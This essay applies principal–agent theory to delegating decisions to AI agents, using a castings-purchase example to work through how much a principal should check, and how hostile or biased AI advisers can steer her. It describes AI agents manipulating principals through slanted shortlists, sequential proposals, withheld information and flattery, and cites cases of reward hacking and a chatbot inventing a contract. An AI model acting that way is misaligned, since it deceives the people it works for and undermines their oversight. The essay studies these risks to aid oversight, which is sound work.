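The case for approving an agent's proposal without reading it assumes that the agent will avoid ruinous projects out of self-interest. An AI system has no job to lose, so this assumption needs a separate defence.

Suppose that a proposal is harmful with probability p, in which case it costs her D, and otherwise brings her B. Signing it unread is worth (1 − p)B − pD. This is positive only if:

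p < B/(B + D)

With B = 1 and D = 99, the limit is 1%. If a good contract saves the company €10,000 and a bad one costs it €990,000, then at a 2% risk the company loses an average of €10,000 on each contract she signs unread. Above the limit, she should refuse every proposal she has not checked, even if most are good.

A small risk of harm can be expressed as a level of congruence, α. With these stakes, an AI that proposes the best foundry 249 times out of 250 and a ruinous one the other time brings the principal (249 − 99)/250 = 0.6 on average, which is the α of the worked example. An AI that always proposes a foundry 60% as good as the best has the same α, so the formula gives the same amount of checking for both. But the principal would see the second AI's faults in any handful of proposals she examined. The first AI has about a two in three chance of making a hundred proposals without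 a bad one, and a principal who judged it on that record would put its α at 1.

*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) considers advice from an AI that is truthful with a known probability and otherwise sends whatever message would hurt the recipient most. If the recipient can adjust her response by degrees, and any information is of some use to her, she can benefit from the advice whenever the AI is more likely than not to be truthful. With many possible states of the world, a probability below one half can be enough. She takes moderate advice at face value and treats extreme advice as if it were less extreme, because a hostile adviser could do the most damage by provoking a drastic reaction.

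Someone who can only approve or reject, and has no information of her own, doesn't have this option. The head of operations who signs contracts without having read the bids is in this position. Dworczak and Smolin show that the best policy for such a person is almost always to follow all of the advice or none of it. She should ignore the advice if the AI is less than 50% likely to be aligned, and the probability needed to justify following it can be far higher. With the stakes above, and half of the foundries ruinous, she would have to be 99% sure that the AI was aligned.

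### Limiting an AI whose alignment is unknown

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask what a person can do if she cannot verify an AI's individual recommendations but still wants to use it. Their designer must decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient benefits and −1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. She knows from past data what share of each group benefits, but not which individuals do.

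The AI is either aligned, in which case it serves the designer's goal, or misaligned, in which case it tries to make her payoff as low as possible. The designer cannot tell which type she faces. Both types know exactly how patients' attributes relate to the benefits of treatment.

In the 2025 version of the model, she gives the AI one or more additional attributes of the patients, perhaps the timing of their irregular heartbeats, and asks how these relate to the need for treatment. She then treats everyone whose reported chance of benefiting is at least one half. She can check the report against the data she already has, so a misaligned AI must keep its lies consistent with the known rates.

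A misaligned AI can pass this check with a false report. Suppose that 40% of patients benefit, and that the attribute splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who benefit. An aligned AI reports this, and the designer treats that group and gets 0.4. A misaligned AI could instead report that nobody in the smaller group benefits and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with her data. She then treats the larger group, none of whom benefit, and gets −0.6.

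The designer can limit the damage by choosing an attribute that singles out few patients. Suppose only 25% of patients benefit from treatment, and the attribute separates 1% of all patients from the other 99%. The AI can then cause her to mistreat at most 1%. It can't persuade her to treat the rest, because she would do so only if she believed at least half of them would benefit, which contradicts her data. However, an aligned AI can also help only that 1%.

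How much discretion she should allow depends on the weight she puts on the worst case. One can read this weight as the probability that the AI is misaligned. For the group in which 40% benefit, the choices are:

| Attribute given to the AI | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the weight on the worst case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that singles out 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
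| One that singles out just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

The middle option exists because a misaligned AI can no longer turn her towards the larger group. That group would contain more than 80% of patients, so half of them could benefit only if the overall rate were above 40%. In groups where fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients benefit, the AI can never use this extra tactic. Each unit of possible gain then comes with exactly one unit of possible loss, so the designer should rely on the AI fully if the weight is below one half and shut it out if the weight is above one half.

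Fudenberg and Liang's 2026 version of *Friend or Foe* gives the designer different controls. She limits how much the AI's inputs can reveal about who will benefit, and she fixes the share of each group that will receive treatment, leaving the AI to choose the individuals. Regulators already use such rates as a warning sign in hiring and lending, since a rate is easier to audit than the merits of each decision.

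Fixing the rate alone does not make the AI more worth using, because when its inputs are unrestricted, a lower rate shrinks the possible gain and the possible loss by the same amount. Restricting the inputs can improve the balance between the two. In an example from Fudenberg and Liang, 4/9 of a group of patients benefit from treatment, and a cautious designer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. If the AI may use any input and picks 4/9 of the group for treatment, the best case is 4/9 and the worst is −4/9. Her weighted payoff is −1/9, so she would rather not use the AI.

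Now suppose she supplies only inputs that might identify patients who are certain to benefit but could never show that a patient's chance was below one third. She treats one sixth of the group. In the best case all of these patients benefit, which is worth 1/6. In the worst case a third of them benefit, so she loses only 1/18. Her weighted payoff is +1/36, so using the AI is now worthwhile.

The main result generalises this lopsided restriction. Where treatment is unlikely to help, the designer should let the AI see evidence that identifies the people who would benefit, but she may need to limit evidence that identifies those it would harm. An aligned AI would use the evidence about harm to avoid mistakes, but a misaligned AI would use it to find the patients treatment would harm most. Where treatment usually helps, she should let the AI see the evidence about harm but may need to limit the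 evidence about benefit.

The designer should also rely on the AI first in the groups where the share that benefits is closest to one half. In an example with three age groups, the shares are 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10. As the designer becomes more cautious, she withdraws the AI first from the group at 1/10, then from the group at 7/10, and keeps it longest in the group at 4/9. Base rates near one half give her more room to restrict the inputs in a way that protects her.

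A designer who follows this advice stops judging individual cases, so the AI has real authority over who receives treatment. She still controls how many cases it decides and what it knows. The head of operations could similarly fix in advance how many parts may move to a new foundry and which supplier records the AI may read.

The result is difficult to apply for two reasons. She would need to find inputs that are informative in one direction only, and the theory assumes that suitable ones exist. The theory also assumes that a misaligned AI is as hostile as possible. An AI with α = 0.6 is a poor match for her aims but isn't hostile to them, and guarding against it as if it were would waste much of what it could do for her. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work.

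### Alignment, accuracy and reach

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues observe that people often delegate to agents who don't quite share their aims. An investor, for example, pays her financial adviser fees that she would rather keep, because he knows more than she does. They therefore ask when an AI is aligned enough for a given purpose, and weigh its alignment against its accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and its reach (the range of problems and actions open to it). The principal may be unsure about all three.

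The conditions under which the principal should let the AI take any decision whatever are severe. If the AI shares her values, she must be willing to defer to its estimates completely. This means that if she learns the AI expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must come to expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, the theorem requires more. She must end up agreeing with the AI's ranking of the available actions once she learns everything about its beliefs and values, which amounts to near-perfect alignment.

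The conditions are much weaker for a limited class of decisions. In one of their examples, the principal thinks that rain is as likely as not, and somebody will offer her a bet on it at a price she doesn't yet know. The AI's forecasts are too close to 50%. It puts the chance of rain at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when rain is impossible. If the bet costs 90 cents and pays a dollar, the AI will turn it down even when rain is certain. She should still let the AI decide, because it does better than she would alone at some prices and no worse at any other. The same forecasts might be a bad basis for some other decision.

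Reach can also make up for misalignment. Suppose Alice can open three kinds of box, with average contents of +2, 0 and −1.67, or leave a box closed and get nothing. If each kind is equally likely to come up, she makes about 0.67 per box, since she leaves the third kind closed. Bob has the same values and beliefs but also comes across two other kinds, with averages of +2.5 and +5. If all five kinds are equally likely, he makes 1.90 per box. Charging Alice a fee would be a form of misalignment, but even if Bob kept 1.20 per box, she would gain by letting him act for her, because she would get 0.70.

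In the castings case, the extra boxes might be foundries in countries whose languages nobody in the purchasing department reads. But wider reach can also make things worse, because an AI system may have options that no human buyer has, including sophisticated ways of manipulating people, and may get the company into fast, high-stakes automated negotiations. A principal who compares the AI with her old buyer only on the problems the old buyer handled will miss both the benefits and the risks of this reach.

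The theory treats both sides as consistent maximisers with definite beliefs, which Herrmann and colleagues admit is rarely true of neural networks. They regard their results as a lower bound on the difficulty of delegating. If handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment even when the agent's reasoning is orderly, it is unlikely to require less when the agent is opaque. They also compare only delegating with not delegating, whereas a principal who keeps formal authority could use the AI's proposals and check some of them.

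### What an AI's private benefit could be

The private benefits that Aghion and Tirole had in mind for a human subordinate, such as perks or an easier job, mean little for a machine. But when the agent is always informed, the formula for the principal's checking, E = (1 − α)B/k, contains neither b nor β. She needs to know what the agent's choices are worth to her, not whether the agent benefits from them. Bergemann and colleagues similarly allow an AI's "preferences" to be read as just shorthand for a coherent pattern of choices.

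Training can produce such a pattern by accident. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) compares the principal–agent problem to cases where developers define a model's objective badly or incompletely, so the model pursues something other than what they wanted. Fudenberg and Liang give the example of training on a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues on reasoning models that found ways to subvert the task. A purchasing agent trained to lower the invoice price might favour foundries that deliver late.

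*Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which personal shopping agents recommend more expensive options when the user seems wealthy, even if the user has asked them not to take advantage of this. The paper does not assume that the agents have intentions. A seller would welcome the pattern, but an agent could also have learned it from how people write about rich and poor customers, so we can't infer a commercial motive from the pattern alone.

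A tendency to please is another candidate. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering, and said the company had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. An agent with this tendency would propose the foundry that the head of operations is most likely to approve. She would then often agree with the agent, and might take that as evidence of a high α.

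According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, meaning goals they would pursue against their users' instructions, though alignment problems may still show up in other ways. If an AI wants only what the principal wants and understands it perfectly, α is 1. She should then sign everything, and she loses nothing even though the AI has all the real authority. But a system with no aims of its own can still have a low α if she forgot to tell it that a late delivery stops the production line.

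*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) also argues that people in organisations tend to open a gap between formal authority and actual control, that an AI agent lacks this tendency, and that the gap moves to whoever designs and configures the agent. If the software company that supplied the purchasing agent also set how it trades price against delay, that company has some of the real authority over the castings contract, and its interests could affect the decision. The head of operations may never have considered the company's own α.

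## How the AI's reports and shortlists steer the person who signs

The head of operations sees the sixty bids only through the AI agent's recommendation, its page of reasons and perhaps a few alternatives. How far the agent can steer her depends partly on how much of this she can verify.

### Hard and soft information

Aghion and Tirole count information as hard only if the receiver can check it instantly and at no cost. An inspection certificate is hard information for a buyer who can look up its number on the inspector's website. The claim "this is the most dependable of the sixty" is soft because the buyer has no such way to check it.

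Hard and soft information allow different forms of steering. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that a sender can withhold hard information but cannot falsify it. If the information is soft, the sender can send any message, whatever the facts are. Economists call such messages cheap talk when sending them has no direct effect on the sender's payoff.

Withholding hard information works less well than one might expect. Suppose an inspector has scored every foundry from 1 to 10, and the AI's report on its favourite leaves out the score. A wary reader assumes a poor score, say 4. Any favourite with a score above 4 would then do better if the report showed it, so she should lower her guess about the scores that stay hidden, and the same reasoning repeats until her guess reaches 1. Economists have known since the early 1980s that this reasoning can lead to full disclosure. But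 it works only if the reader knows that the scores exist and that the AI has them. If she has never heard of the inspector, she won't notice that the score has been left out.

The words "instantly and at no cost" matter a great deal with AI agents. An agent can assemble a four-hundred-page annex of genuine certificates in minutes, but the head of operations would need two weeks to verify them. Until she has done so, they are soft information for her, and she cannot tell from the annex's length how much of it she could check before the deadline.

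Detail can also make soft information look hard. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot told him it had negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and a 30% royalty, and named a real place in his town where he could sign. He prepared carefully, but the meeting never took place, and he eventually realised the chatbot had made up both the contract and the appointment.

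### When an agent gains from an uninformed principal

Would a subordinate help his boss to check his work? Aghion and Tirole suppose that he already knows something that would make her investigation cheaper, such as which ten foundries are worth a visit. He can tell her or keep it to himself. If she has formal authority, telling her changes his payoff by roughly:

(β − e)b × (the resulting rise in E)

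The agent gets βb if the principal is informed and eb on average if she is not, so making it easier for her to check benefits the agent only if β exceeds e.

In the earlier worked example, β was 0.6, higher than the human agent's e of 0.29. He usually finds nothing himself, so he would want the principal to know more. If his help lowered her checking cost k from 2 to 1.5, her checking effort would rise from 0.41 to 0.58. His payoff would rise from 0.334 to 0.393, and hers from 0.346 to 0.380.

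An AI agent with e = 1 always knows which option it prefers, so informing the principal can lower but never raise its chance of getting that option. If the AI's stake is b = 1 and β is again 0.6, the fall in k from 2 to 0.5 that made her better off in the earlier example lowers the AI's payoff from 0.92 to 0.68. The same conflict exists for any β below 1. An AI that is nearly always informed and has any such stake does better by leaving her uninformed, even if it agrees with her about most things.

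The effect is proportional to b, so it is zero if the AI has no stake of its own. Such an AI neither gains nor loses when she checks, and the model gives it no reason to tell her about the ten foundries unasked. What it discloses then depends on how its developer trained it and on what she asks for.

The formula for her checking effort contained neither b nor β, but both matter once she relies on the AI for what she needs to check it. Suppose a developer trained a purchasing agent on how often buyers accepted its proposals. The agent might then behave as though acceptance were a private benefit, and it could have learned to write reports that are tiring to check, even if nobody planned this.

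Giving the agent formal authority removes the reason for secrecy. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, an agent whom nobody can overrule never loses when the principal learns more, and he may benefit from her suggestions if his own search fails. An agent who is certain to be informed gains nothing from her suggestions, so he won't share what he knows if doing so takes any effort.

### Asking a biased expert

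In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a person can learn from soft information when the expert supplying it wants something slightly different. They found that the expert in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, and that the ranges are more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

Suppose the head of operations must decide how many castings to order, measured in units of 10,000. The best order for the company, called the state, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the expert knows where. Her loss is the square of the gap between her order and the state. The expert wants an order larger than the state by d, and his loss is the square of the gap between her order and that target.

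Exact reports cannot work here. If she believed every figure, an expert with d = 0.1 would add 0.1 to each. She would learn to subtract 0.1, and he would then add more. A vague report can remain credible because the expert can exaggerate only by a large amount. If he can say only "low" or "high", calling a very low state "high" would lead her to place a larger order than even he wants.

The dividing line x lies where the expert is indifferent between the two words. After "low" she orders the middle of the lower range, x/2, and after "high" the middle of the upper range, (1 + x)/2. His target at the line, x + d, must be equally far from both, which gives:

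x = 1/2 − 2d

At d = 0.1 the line is at 0.3, and she orders either 0.15 or 0.65. A range of length L adds L³/12 to her average loss, so her average loss with advice is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. At d = 0.3 the formula puts the line below zero, so there is no line and advice conveys nothing. Her best choice is then to order 0.5 every time, for an average loss of 1/12.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares asking an expert for advice with letting him decide. An expert who decides uses everything he knows but always orders d more than the person he decides for would want, so her loss is d².

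| Bias, d | She asks, then decides | She delegates | She decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.083 |

Dessein found that the principal should delegate unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, note that in the uniform case delegating is better than asking for advice whenever the expert's advice would tell her anything, which here means a bias below 0.25. Between 0.25 and about 0.29, his advice would tell her nothing, but she should still let him decide. Above that, she should decide alone.

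This differs from the earlier finding that a principal with a fully informed AI agent should keep formal authority, because there she could investigate, and her authority was useful whenever she had learned something. In Dessein's comparison she can't investigate, so keeping the decision only lets her second-guess what she hears. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. An agent who fears a veto adjusts his proposal to what she will accept, so it reveals less of what he knows. Requiring the head of operations to sign without time to check could therefore be worse for her than requiring no signature.

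All these results assume that she knows the AI's bias, d. Kolotilin and colleagues, for example, take everything except the state to be common knowledge. If she believes that the bias is 0.1 when it is 0.3, she will delegate, expecting to lose 0.010, and will lose 0.090. She would have lost 0.083 by ignoring the AI. If she believes that the AI has no bias and enters whatever figure it reports, she has in effect delegated without deciding to, and she also loses d².

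We also don't know whether an AI behaves like the expert in this theory, who adjusts his reports to how she interprets them. If an AI overstates every order by 1,000 castings, whatever she does with the figure, she can compare some of its reports with the outcomes and learn to subtract the excess. Its reports then give her everything she needs. The theory would be more relevant if training rewarded the AI for getting larger orders approved.

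An AI might instead lean towards getting some foundry approved, no matter which. Its statements of confidence would then be worthless, since it would express high confidence in everything, but its rankings could still be informative. In *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and the buyer wants at most one. Her value for each good, and for buying nothing, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the seller says nothing, each good is worth 1/2 to her on average and she buys half the time. If he names the better one, it is worth 2/3 on average and she buys two thirds of the time. He has no reason to lie about which is better because he earns the same from both. Wolitzky doubts that this result is robust, since even a slight preference between the goods could determine what the seller says.

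A principal can also improve the advice she gets by limiting her own choices beforehand. Kolotilin and colleagues study a principal who rules out some decisions but stays free to choose among the rest. In their examples, a university allows itself only two answers in a tenure case, promotion or dismissal, and a company sets up its business software to block certain trades.

Suppose d = 0.3 and the head of operations permits only orders of 0.34 and 0.66. The expert recommends the smaller order when the state is below 0.2 and the larger one otherwise. She has no reason to choose the other order, and her average loss is about 0.058, which is better than any entry in the last row of the table. Both orders are larger than the 0.1 and 0.6 she would choose given what he tells her, because she accepts part of his bias to get some of his knowledge.

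### Who draws up the list

The head of operations gains from a restricted menu when she designs it, but when she uses a purchasing agent, the AI usually designs it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied the power to set the menu in public budgets. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a level of spending, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law. The official wants as much spending as possible and knows what the voters will accept.

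Suppose the head of operations wants six weeks' stock of castings and dislikes a week too many as much as a week too few. The AI agent favours large stocks and proposes a single figure, which she can accept or reject. If rejecting it would leave her with four weeks' stock, she will accept anything up to eight. If it would leave her with two weeks, she will accept up to ten, and if it would leave her with none, up to twelve. The worse her fallback is, the further the AI can move her from what she wants. She already fully understands each proposal, so better information about it would not help her.

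Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters may be better off if the official can raise some money without asking them, a result they called seemingly perverse. In the castings example, the company could let the AI order four weeks' stock without her signature. Her fallback would then be four weeks, and she would approve at most eight. Giving up formal authority over the first four weeks would leave her two weeks from her ideal, when she might otherwise have been six weeks away.

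The timing of a proposal can also worsen her fallback. Aghion and Tirole point out that an agent whose project suits him better than it suits his boss may want to submit it late, when she has less time to investigate and overrule him. A late proposal could therefore deserve extra scrutiny. They did not work this out formally, and lateness would be hard to use as a warning sign with an AI agent whose proposals are late only because the bids came in late.

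A shortlist may give her no more control than a single proposal. The AI picks three of the sixty foundries, which it can do in 34,220 ways, and she then chooses one of the three. Suppose the AI's favourite foundry ranks twentieth on her own scale. If the AI lists it with her thirtieth and fortieth choices, she will freely choose the twentieth, provided she prefers it to having no supplier. The same method works for any favourite except her bottom two, even if the report contains only hard information and she studies all three candidates thoroughly. She can avoid being steered this way only by looking at a foundry that is not on the list.

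A board that votes on a series of proposals may have even less protection. Suppose three directors have budgets of 40, 30 and 30, and an AI agent drafts proposals that favour a central computing fund. It first proposes 41, 31 and 0, with 28 for the fund, and the first two directors vote for it. It then proposes 0, 32 and 1, and the second and third directors vote for that. Finally it proposes 1, 0 and 2, and the first and third directors vote in favour. A majority has approved every step, and the fund now has 97 of the 100.

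Foresight would not necessarily save the short-sighted directors in this example. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proved that an agenda setter who can keep making proposals gets its favourite outcome even from sophisticated voters, whatever the initial default. The result holds under a condition on preferences that many problems of dividing resources satisfy. A single person who signs is safer, because each proposal she accepts must leave her at least as well off as the one before.

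These theories take her preferences as given. Ji argues that AI systems can also shape the terms in which people see their options, for example by turning need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. In the castings case, the system might measure dependability as the share of last year's deliveries that arrived on time, which ignores whether a late delivery stopped the line. She may then rank the foundries by that number herself. Ji's argument is philosophical and mainly concerns large choices such as careers, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

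### How firmly a model holds to its recommendation

If an AI's recommendations don't reflect the head of operations' priorities, she might hope to correct them by explaining her situation. *Behavioural feasible set* tested how far that works. The researcher wrote twenty business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. One option fitted the values that AI developers train into their models, such as safety, honesty and privacy, and the other served a legitimate business aim, such as lower costs. In one dilemma, tests show that contamination in a food is rising but still below the legal limit, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source.

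Each model answered every dilemma fifty times in a neutral version and fifty times under each of three kinds of pressure. The added text said that shareholders were demanding cost cuts, that bankruptcy was likely within months, or that competitors had already chosen the business option. The study counted a reversal when a model favoured the value-based option in the neutral version but chose the business option more than half the time under pressure.

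| Model | Dilemmas in which it favoured the value-based option at first | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two commercial models gave the value-based answer every time in the neutral version, but they differed under pressure. One dilemma was whether subscriptions should renew automatically or only if the customer opts in. GPT-5 mini chose opt-in in all fifty neutral runs but in at most three of fifty under each kind of pressure. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose opt-in every time. Under pressure, two companies with the same problem and prompt would have received opposite advice if they had bought from different suppliers. Neither model reversed on any dilemma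 about physical safety or honesty.

The study explains this stubbornness with a budget, κ, for how far a prompt can move a model from its default behaviour. If a model favours an option with probability p, bringing it to even odds takes a budget of at least:

−½ ln(4p(1 − p))

This comes to 0.51 when p is 90%, 1.61 when it is 99% and 2.76 when it is 99.9%. A default that looks only slightly firmer can therefore be much harder to overturn. Nobody outside the developer can observe κ, so the experiment tests the idea only indirectly.

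The study's conclusion that better prompting cannot solve the problem goes further than its evidence. Its prompts applied pressure in a sentence or two and required a one-letter answer. They did not tell a model how the company weighs cost against privacy, or ask it to argue for the other side. The wording of the pressure also had odd effects. When the aligned Llama model was told that competitors had chosen the business option, it became more likely to choose the value-based one in nine of the twenty dilemmas.

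Comparing the two Llama models is also less straightforward than it looks from the percentages. Before alignment training, the model chose almost at random, picking the value-based option 49% of the time on average. Where it did favour that option, it picked it only 58% of the time on average. With fifty answers per version, the sampling error alone is about seven percentage points, so some of its reversals may be noise. All four models are small, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

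Firmness in an AI adviser can be useful. A company may want an adviser that won't recommend running a contaminated production line even when shareholders are impatient. A buyer can also discover a firm default more easily by testing the software before signing the contract.

In a second experiment, which bears more directly on shortlists, the two Llama models ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability by priority in eight decisions, such as where to cut costs. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. After training, the figures were 28% and 42%. The training changed whom the model favoured but did not make it neutral, since the rankings were nearly as lopsided as before. A manager who asked either model for three ways to cut costs could receive a list that already reflected such an ordering,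 and she could not tell this from the list.

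## Why people check the AI less

The head of operations could uncover a slanted shortlist by studying foundries that are not on it. She will probably spend less time doing this for an AI agent's proposal than for a human buyer's, because she can have far more agents working for her, may have to answer each one faster, and has less to gain from checking as the agents improve.

### Many agents and one person's attention

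Aghion and Tirole considered a principal with authority over m identical subordinates. She has one working day to divide among them, so the cost of checking depends on her total effort. Suppose the subordinates are all AI agents that always know what their options are worth, and her cost is k(mE)²/2. She then checks each agent with effort:

E = (1 − α)B/(km)

The table uses the earlier values α = 0.6, B = 1 and k = 2, and each agent makes one proposal per round. Her payoff is net of the cost of checking but not of the cost of running the agents.

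| AI agents, m | Checking effort per agent, E | Proposals she judges for herself per round | Her payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 6.04 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 60.04 |

She judges about one proposal for herself every five rounds, however many agents she has. Her checking adds 0.04 to her payoff in every row, and the rest of her payoff comes from approving proposals without reading them.

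Aghion and Tirole found that a firm with human subordinates should always overload its managers to some extent, meaning that the last recruit costs more than he brings in, leaving aside his effect on how hard the others work. He is still worth hiring because he takes up some of the boss's attention, which encourages his colleagues' initiative. Critics of the large conglomerates of the 1960s, by contrast, complained that head offices were responsible for too many units, whose strategy they could neither understand nor influence.

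In the earlier example with human agents, a principal with ten subordinates instead of one would check each with effort 0.04 instead of 0.41, and each subordinate would raise his effort from 0.29 to 0.48. Aghion and Tirole remark that she would do even better by committing to play golf instead of checking, but nobody would believe she would stick to it. Having many subordinates is more convincing because the work fills her time.

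This argument for overload fails with AI agents, because an agent that is always informed does not look harder when its principal is busy. Each further agent earns the principal αB from proposals she approves without reading, and costs a fixed amount f to run. If f is above αB, a further agent loses money, with no offsetting gain. If f is below αB, a further agent always earns more than it costs, and the model sets no limit on how many she should have. In the example, this threshold is 0.6. For human subordinates it is 0.3, because an unchecked human finds a project only half the time.

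The head of operations can therefore end up with a hundred agents and almost no checking through a series of steps that each make her better off. But every step relies on the same estimate of α. If an agent costs 0.5 to run and α is 0.6, each one earns her about 0.1 per round. If α is actually 0.4, each one loses about 0.1, and a hundred of them lose about 10. She would still be judging only one proposal every five rounds. A bad proposal from one agent is a warning about others that run the same model with the same instructions, but she learns little from it about agents with different briefs and data.

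An extra minute of checking takes her the same effort whichever agent she checks, so when the stakes differ she should spend it where (1 − α)B is largest. If one agent handles castings and nine order stationery, she should check the castings and sign all the stationery orders without reading them.

Aghion and Tirole also argue that hiring quickly overloads a firm's principal, while hiring slowly gives her time to get better at supervising. As she improves, her subordinates show less initiative. A company that adds AI agents slowly avoids this loss of initiative and gives up only what the extra agents would have earned in the meantime.

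The number of agents can understate the workload, because one agent that asks fifty questions a day may take up as much attention as fifty agents that ask one each. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that agents often stop mid-task to ask for permission. Users approve one prompt after another and no longer look closely at what they approve, which people in the industry call "approval fatigue". To judge a request properly, a user may need to follow the agent's plan, the software tools it has chosen and its exchanges with other programs, and the agent produces all this faster than anyone can read it.

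An executive may also receive too little information to know what to check. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, and a manager who turns the summary into a briefing. Nobody makes an obvious mistake, but the briefing can still omit the assumptions and doubts in the original assessment. An executive who read every word of it would still not know what to question. Hill offers this as a theory and does not measure how often it happens.

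### Deadlines

Aghion and Tirole studied urgency with a version of the model in which the principal starts investigating only when a proposal arrives. Suppose a foundry offers the company spare capacity for the next T hours, and the AI agent proposes which parts to have cast there. The capacity is worth B an hour if it is used for the parts that suit the head of operations best, and αB an hour on average if it is used for the agent's choice. It is worth nothing until she signs. She can sign at once or first spend time working out the best parts herself.

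Each hour of waiting costs her αB. Waiting pays off only if she finds the answer, after which she gains (1 − α)B for every hour that is left. Suppose she makes such discoveries at a steady rate of λ per hour. After S hours of looking without success, she should continue only if:

λ(T − S)(1 − α)B > αB

At the start S is zero, so checking is worthwhile only if:

λT > α/(1 − α)

If this holds, she should look until the remaining time falls to α/(1 − α) divided by λ, and then sign whatever the agent has proposed. In Aghion and Tirole's general rule, later profits are also discounted and discoveries can become rarer as the search goes on. Both give her less reason to keep looking.

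The next table assumes one discovery an hour on average.

| Congruence, α | Shortest offer worth checking | Longest she should look if the offer lasts 10 hours | Chance that she finds the answer in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 8.5 hours | over 99% |
| 0.8 | 4 hours | 6 hours | over 99% |
| 0.9 | 9 hours | 1 hour | 63% |
| 0.95 | 19 hours | 0 | 0 |

A small change in α can have a large effect near the limit. With a ten-hour offer, she has a 63% chance of judging the matter herself when α is 0.90, but she signs at once when α is 0.91.

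These figures assume that the agent's information is soft, meaning that she cannot easily verify it. If she could verify at a glance what the agent's choice of parts was worth to her, she would sign immediately whenever it was the best choice and look further only when it was not.

AI agents can give her more time or less. An agent that finishes its report in ten minutes leaves her more of the ten hours than a human buyer who takes until the afternoon. But if other manufacturers' agents also answer within minutes, the foundry has no reason to hold its offer open for ten hours, and she works no faster than before.

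For the rule to hold, an unread proposal must also be worth something to her on average. If a small chance of disaster makes that average negative, as in the earlier example of a €990,000 loss, she loses nothing by waiting and shouldn't sign the proposal unread, however short the deadline is.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which had hidden instructions to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. In the study of time pressure, described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each problem. The limit generally lowered accuracy, and people continued to rely heavily on the assistant. Its correct answers partly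 offset the loss from hurrying, while its wrong answers lowered accuracy with or without the limit.

### When a better AI makes people try less

The formula E = (1 − α)B/k implies that a principal checks a better AI less. If α rises from 0.6 to 0.9 with k = 2, her checking effort falls from 0.20 to 0.05. She has no reason to regret this, because her payoff rises from 0.64 to about 0.90. In this case, she both does the checking and bears any loss from checking too little.

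In many companies these are different people. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the Aghion–Tirole model to a principal who has both an AI and a human subordinate. It reverses the roles of the earlier sections, so that the AI picks the principal's favourite project whenever the AI succeeds, and the human has interests of his own. In the castings company, he could be a buyer who works alongside the AI and prefers foundries that are pleasant to deal with.

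The AI succeeds with probability E, which takes the place of the principal's own checking effort. The buyer chooses his probability e of becoming informed, at a cost to him of e²/2, and his best project is worth b = 1 to him. If the AI has the final say, his knowledge matters only when the AI fails, so he chooses e = 1 − E. The principal then gets:

u_P = EB + (1 − E)²αB

Athey and colleagues say the buyer is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". The table shows how this affects the principal when α = 0.9 and B = 1. The last column gives her payoff if the buyer has the final say instead, assuming he likes her favourite project as much as his own (β = 1).

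| AI succeeds, E | Buyer's effort, e | Principal's payoff, AI has authority | Principal's payoff, buyer has authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 44% | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 89% | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

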